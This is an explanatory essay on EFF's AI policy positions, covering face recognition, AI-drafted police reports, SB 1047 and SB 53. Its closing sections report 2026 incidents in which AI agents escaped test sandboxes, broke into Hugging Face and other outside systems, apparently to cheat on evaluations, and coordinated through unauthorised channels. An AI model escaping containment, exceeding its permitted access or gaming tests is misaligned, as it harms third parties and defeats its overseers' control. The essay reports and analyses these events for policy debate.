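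Face recognition has become much more accurate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, continually tests the software. When the photographs are good and the right person is in a database of 12 million people, the best programs have failed to rank that person first in only about one search in a thousand. In 2019 NIST also found that many programs for comparing two photographs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, although some of the most accurate programs showed much smaller differences. These tests measure only the software, so they don't cover police errors such as a detective receiving a name from an email list and failing to check where the person lives.

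The California Police Chiefs Association, which supported AB 1814, says that face recognition has been used in 40,000 human trafficking cases in North America and helped rescue 15,000 children. It also cites the gunman who killed five people at a Maryland newspaper in 2018, whom police identified with the technology. This is also case evidence, and it doesn't show how many of the crimes police would have solved anyway. But some would probably have gone unsolved, and a complete ban is justified only if its benefits outweigh that harm. That judgment depends largely on how much weight one gives to the danger of covert tracking, and accuracy tests can't determine that weight.

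### AI-written police reports

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation of Draft One, a product for writing police reports from Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras. An officer first enters a few details, such as the type of crime. Draft One transcribes the camera's audio but does not use the video, and a version of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes it into the department's records. Draft One does not keep the draft after the officer closes the window.

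EFF found that an Axon product manager had told a roundtable that the company deletes the police report drafts generated by its Draft One software "by design", to spare its customers "disclosure headaches". If a report says that a suspect made a threatening gesture, a defence lawyer can't check the original draft to find out whether the officer saw the gesture or the software inferred it from the audio. Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a word processor has one author, whereas Draft One produces text that the officer did not write. This is a good answer because a court may need to know whether a claim in the signed report came from the officer or the software.

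The audit logs show when an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but Axon's manuals describe no way to export a list of all the reports drafted with the product. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce one. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from a four-month period, but only because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon itself kept track of which reports were drafted with the product.

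The records requests and manuals are strong evidence of what Draft One fails to keep, but they don't show whether its drafts contain many errors, which is hard to check without the drafts.

California addressed this with SB 524, now section 13663 of the state's Penal Code. Since January 2026, police must disclose in a report if any of it was written with AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The department must keep the first draft for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Vendors may not sell the data. EFF supported the law as "a good first step" and has raised the possibility of a ban, since it thinks police should not use AI to write reports at all.

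Police chiefs hope Axon's Draft One software will make up for a shortage of officers. The chief in East Palo Alto, California, where eight of 36 posts were vacant, told KQED that faster reports would be a win if they were no less accurate. The first controlled trial did not find the time savings Axon had advertised. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One or write as usual, and timed 755 reports from opening to submission.

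Their main estimate was that AI saved about 30 minutes a report, but a few extremely long reports made the estimate so uncertain that AI could instead have added time. Without the longest 5% of reports, the AI group was about three minutes slower, which was also not a statistically significant difference. An analysis that limits the influence of extreme values puts the effect between a fifth less time and a fifth more. This range excludes the 82% saving claimed in Axon's publicity, but a modest saving remains possible. The researchers suggest that officers already use templates and spend much of their time entering data about people and property, which Draft One does not do. They also caution that they studied only one department.

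Later evidence is also discouraging. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave up Draft One after three months because reviewing the drafts took up much of the time saved. The ACLU cites a 2025 study in which a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. It also describes an experiment in which 92 senior officers rated 80 reports without knowing which 20 came from Draft One. The officers saw no reliable difference in overall quality but rated the AI reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move an average report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. The ratings reflect the officers' impressions rather than a count of errors, and because accuracy was one of five ratings, the result could more easily be due to chance.

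### Government decisions about people

EFF's objection goes further when governments use AI to help decide what happens to someone. It wants AI kept out of these decisions entirely, including those about arrest, deportation, foster care and medical care. Its main reason is that a program trained on biased records will repeat the bias. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, for example, its residents will have more arrests on record, and a program may rate them as more dangerous even if they commit no more crime.

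EFF does not think a human reviewer solves this problem. The face recognition cases partly support that view, since the detectives in Maryland looked at the match themselves and agreed with it.

Supporters of such software reply that the records are biased because people made biased decisions, and that people will keep making them. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used records of New York City bail decisions to compare judges with an algorithm. They estimated that the algorithm could have reduced jailing before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime, and could have achieved such gains while narrowing racial disparities. That was a simulation, and real judges may ignore a program's advice or follow it selectively. Still, it shows that biased records alone don't prove that a decision made with AI will be worse than one made without it.

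EFF's reasoning is less absolute than its conclusion. EFF says AI can't reliably make fair and explainable decisions "yet", which is a reason to exclude today's systems but not necessarily later ones. Accountability is a better reason for a permanent rule. Someone who loses a benefit can ask an official to explain the decision, but a vendor may keep its software secret. A single flaw in that software can also affect thousands of people before anyone notices.

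### The June 2026 testimony

Secrecy is an even greater obstacle in intelligence and military work, which Matthew Guariglia discussed before a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. He argued that the amount of work needed to follow one person used to protect privacy. AI can now combine information about huge numbers of people with little effort. In one of Guariglia's examples, a language model infers someone's association with a mosque from their visits to its website, their reactions to its social media posts and their phone's location during services. The government could do this without probable cause, the evidence of wrongdoing that a warrant requires.

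Guariglia had fewer cases here than EFF has on policing. He pointed to China's use of AI to find dissidents and to an AI mistake that sent Department of Homeland Security recruits into the field without proper training. He did not identify an American whom an intelligence agency had harmed with generative AI, and said that more serious errors are probably classified. That is plausible, but it is a problem for EFF's demand that AI laws target demonstrated harms, because a secret programme can harm people for years before anyone outside it can demonstrate the harm.

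The most specific dispute in the testimony was between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Guariglia said the Pentagon demanded that the company make its technology available for all purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans. He told the subcommittee that the government labels companies that refuse such demands a supply chain risk, which may make them reluctant to sell the government tools it needs for cybersecurity. The Pentagon has said it wanted Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes and had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans. But "lawful" is a weak limit as long as agencies can buy personal data from brokers without a warrant.

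Guariglia therefore asked Congress to change surveillance law. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House passed by 219 votes to 199 in 2024, would close this data broker loophole. He also wanted Congress to reform Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the National Security Agency compels companies to hand over digital communications, including those of some Americans. Both measures would reduce the data available for AI to analyse. He opposed requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model, and argued that the government could deal with new security risks by securing its own systems.

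## Forecasts and incident reports: SB 1047 and frontier AI safety rules

EFF can cite cases of police arresting people after a false face match. No AI system has caused a catastrophe that anyone could study the same way, so the debate about frontier models began with forecasts. In 2026 the debate also drew on incident reports, after AI agents broke into the computers of several outside organisations.

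### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The operations threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model, according to a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

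Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol naming the tests it would run. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of one remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model committing serious crimes on its own.

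The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups that could not afford to work on large models. The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 (Morgan Lewis, *California’s SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements*, 2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### From "support if amended" to opposition

EFF (2024) took a "support if amended" position in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March. But the amendment it wanted would have left only the bill's CalCompute provisions, so EFF was against the safety rules from the start. In its October recap of the session, EFF said it had opposed SB 1047 and counted the bill's defeat as a victory.

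The public record does not show when EFF changed its official position. The Assembly committee still listed EFF under "support if amended" on 18 June, though its staff may have carried the label over from the March letter.

### EFF's objections and the amended text

Several of EFF's objections concerned wording that legislators later changed. The March bill counted a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model as a safety incident, and EFF complained that the bill defined neither part of the phrase. By June the definition covered only incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The final bill still had a catch-all for other harms of "comparable severity". EFF had asked who would decide which harms were comparable, and that job would have fallen to the courts.

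EFF also objected to criminal penalties for developers who wrongly predicted that a model would be safe. Under the March text, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, before training, that the model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this "limited duty exemption" a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, and Wiener accepted the change at the June hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript.

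The bill still required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury until legislators dropped that penalty in August. In September, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote that critics misrepresented the bill when they warned of jail for developers. Perjury requires a knowing lie, so even under the earlier text, anyone who made an honest mistake about a model's safety was unlikely to go to prison.

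The privacy objection is stronger. Companies that run large computing clusters would have had to record the identity, payment details and internet addresses of any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model. They would have had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request, and the bill did not say that a court had to approve the request. But few people would have been affected, because even the smallest cluster under the bill would need about 12 days at full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations, and the customer would spend about $100 million.

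EFF feared that the power to shut models down would give the government control over lawful uses. The June amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, so it did not cover open models that other people had downloaded. The Attorney General could ask a court to order a shutdown, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat. These limits answer most of the objection. EFF's wider distrust of official discretion has more support since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which EFF discussed in a June 2026 post on "retaliatory" regulation. A government that penalises a company for refusing to help with surveillance might also misuse a safety law.

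### Whether a model can be safe or unsafe

EFF took its most general objection from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety is not a property of a model. Their example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures the reader to a malicious web page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model that writes it has no access to the page it links to. A developer could therefore prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all.

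This argument is convincing for phishing, but SB 1047 did not cover phishing as such. Instructions for making a pathogen more contagious are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and a developer can test whether a model provides them. The bill also excluded harms from information that was already public.

The argument is stronger when someone else alters the model. SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for copies that others had adapted using up to 3 × 10^25 computing operations. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of such copies. It cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), while OpenAI said that about 200,000 were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. In response, the committee let a state agency revise the limit from 2027.

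### Self-certification and present harms

After the veto, EFF still complained that the bill relied on "a shaky self-certification mechanism". The final text no longer included the limited duty exemption, and it required a yearly independent audit from 2026. But developers would have written their own safety protocols, chosen their own tests, hired their own auditors and sent the state a signed statement of compliance, so the criticism was partly fair. It also fits poorly with EFF's other complaints, because the obvious remedy is a regulator that tests models itself, and EFF opposes licensing.

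EFF opposed SB 1047 mainly because, it argued, focusing on "speculative, long-term, catastrophic outcomes" draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. The evidence for this is mixed. In the same year, Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination and many states regulated political deepfakes, according to a review by EFF (2025), so legislators could evidently deal with both kinds of harm. California's own bill on algorithmic discrimination, AB 2930, failed that session, but nothing shows that SB 1047 was the reason.

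### The case against waiting

The Assembly committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that legislatures will almost certainly act too late if they wait for concrete harm. The center reasoned that AI develops faster than legislatures work, nobody can reliably predict a new system's abilities, and the most advanced systems soon spread beyond the few companies that first build them.

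EFF's word "speculative" does not answer this argument. It means that the evidence for an outcome is thin, not that the outcome is unlikely, and even a small chance of mass casualties may justify some precautions. But the argument doesn't show that SB 1047's precautions were the right ones. Developers passed 10^26 operations in 2025, so models of the size covered by the bill did arrive quickly, but the committee had conceded that such models might be completely harmless.

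EFF got the veto it wanted, and Newsom's reasons partly matched its own. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Unlike EFF, however, he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### SB 53 and federal preemption

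Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It asks large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The two bills differ in most other respects:

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
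| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remained | No ban on release |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incidents to report | Those that raised the risk of a critical harm | Mostly those that caused death, injury or catastrophic damage |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

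The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed SB 53's supporters and opponents shortly before the final vote, and EFF was not among them. Oakland Privacy, which had shared EFF's position on SB 1047, supported SB 53. The new law avoids much of what EFF had criticised. It does not require customer records or allow shutdown orders, and it exempts statements about risk that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. But it relies on developers' own accounts even more than SB 1047 did.

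SB 53 also revived CalCompute. EFF had asked California to fund the cluster fully and keep it independent of the companies it would compete with. The law sets up a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, but only if the legislature provides the money. The cluster would preferably be within the University of California, which may accept private donations. Those donations could create the dependence EFF was worried about.

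EFF defends the states' right to pass such laws even when it dislikes them. When members of Congress tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, EFF wrote that a broad moratorium would favour "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules". In arguing against AB 412, however, EFF said that copyright was a federal matter. The positions are compatible because Congress has passed a detailed copyright statute but no comparable law on AI.

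### The 2026 security breaches

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software safely) and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

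Outside researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. OpenAI had not disclosed the incidents. Anthropic reported four intrusions by its model Claude, and Google confirmed that Gemini had also hacked other companies. These details come from *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

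EFF blamed the Hugging Face breach on poor security. In September Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues cited reports by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR, and concluded that stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or limited the breach. They told legislators to concentrate on "immediate, demonstrated risks" and close gaps in existing law. In its November framework, EFF also attributed the wider run of breaches to poor security, including one that affected the website of Australia's healthcare system. McKinney and Python added that the developers discovered most of the incidents long after they happened because they had not monitored the tests properly.

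Two writers for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, largely agree. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the failures to faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warns that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. A company that presents a breach as its model's feat also diverts attention from its precautions.

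Others see the incidents as a warning of something worse. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), stresses that hundreds of separate agents coordinated the Hugging Face attack through message boards that nobody had authorised. It calls the incidents a glimpse of what autonomous systems could mean for critical infrastructure. Public Citizen, a consumer group, urges Congress in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) to act before a disaster causes irreversible harm.

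### Security failure and loss of control

These readings are compatible. A weak sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. They were apparently trying to cheat on the test, a form of reward hacking, which EFF's 2017 notebook listed as a safety problem. OpenAI groups the breach with "other misaligned model activity", meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, and wants better alignment as well as better security.

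EFF's advice makes sense either way. Security researchers routinely run hostile programs in isolation, and AI developers can treat a model under test the same way. It is unclear how long this will work. Quintin and McKinney (2026) say in *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse* that any software people use has a vulnerability somewhere. A sandbox is also software, so an agent that is good at finding flaws may find one in the sandbox that contains it. Standard precautions would probably have stopped many of the 2026 breaches, but they may not contain more capable models.

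When Guariglia (2026) warned Congress against hoarding software flaws, his example was EternalBlue, which the National Security Agency discovered and other countries later exploited.

The breaches are not evidence that AI will cause mass casualties. The damage was limited, and nobody has shown that the agents were pursuing anything beyond a better score. But in 2024 EFF gave "machines going rogue" as an example of a speculative outcome, and a mild version of it has now happened. EFF has kept its test for AI rules, but because the risk has now been demonstrated, it accepts that legislators may need to pass new rules to stop AI companies "taking unreasonable risks with the public's security". That standard covers risks that have not yet caused harm, much as SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risks did, although EFF applies it to security breaches rather than catastrophes. The harm from waiting was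 tolerable here because the victims could repair their systems, but deaths in an engineered pandemic could not be reversed.

Existing law has the kind of gaps EFF wants to close. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that there may be no clear-cut way to hold the companies liable. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, mostly punishes intentional access, which is hard to prove when a company's agents chose the target themselves. Hugging Face decided not to sue.

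OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the breaches either, according to *Media Monitor*, because state laws require reports only of far more serious incidents. Before passing SB 53, legislators narrowed several of its categories to incidents that actually cause harm. SB 1047 might have covered the Hugging Face breach. Its definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request and critical failures of technical controls, if they raised the risk of a critical harm.

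This is a problem for EFF's approach, because legislators who wait for evidence of harm need to hear about the smaller failures that come first. Thallam suggests Congress could create an incident-reporting system. EFF could support one without changing its principles, because a duty to report breaches doesn't require a forecast of catastrophe or a licence to release a model.
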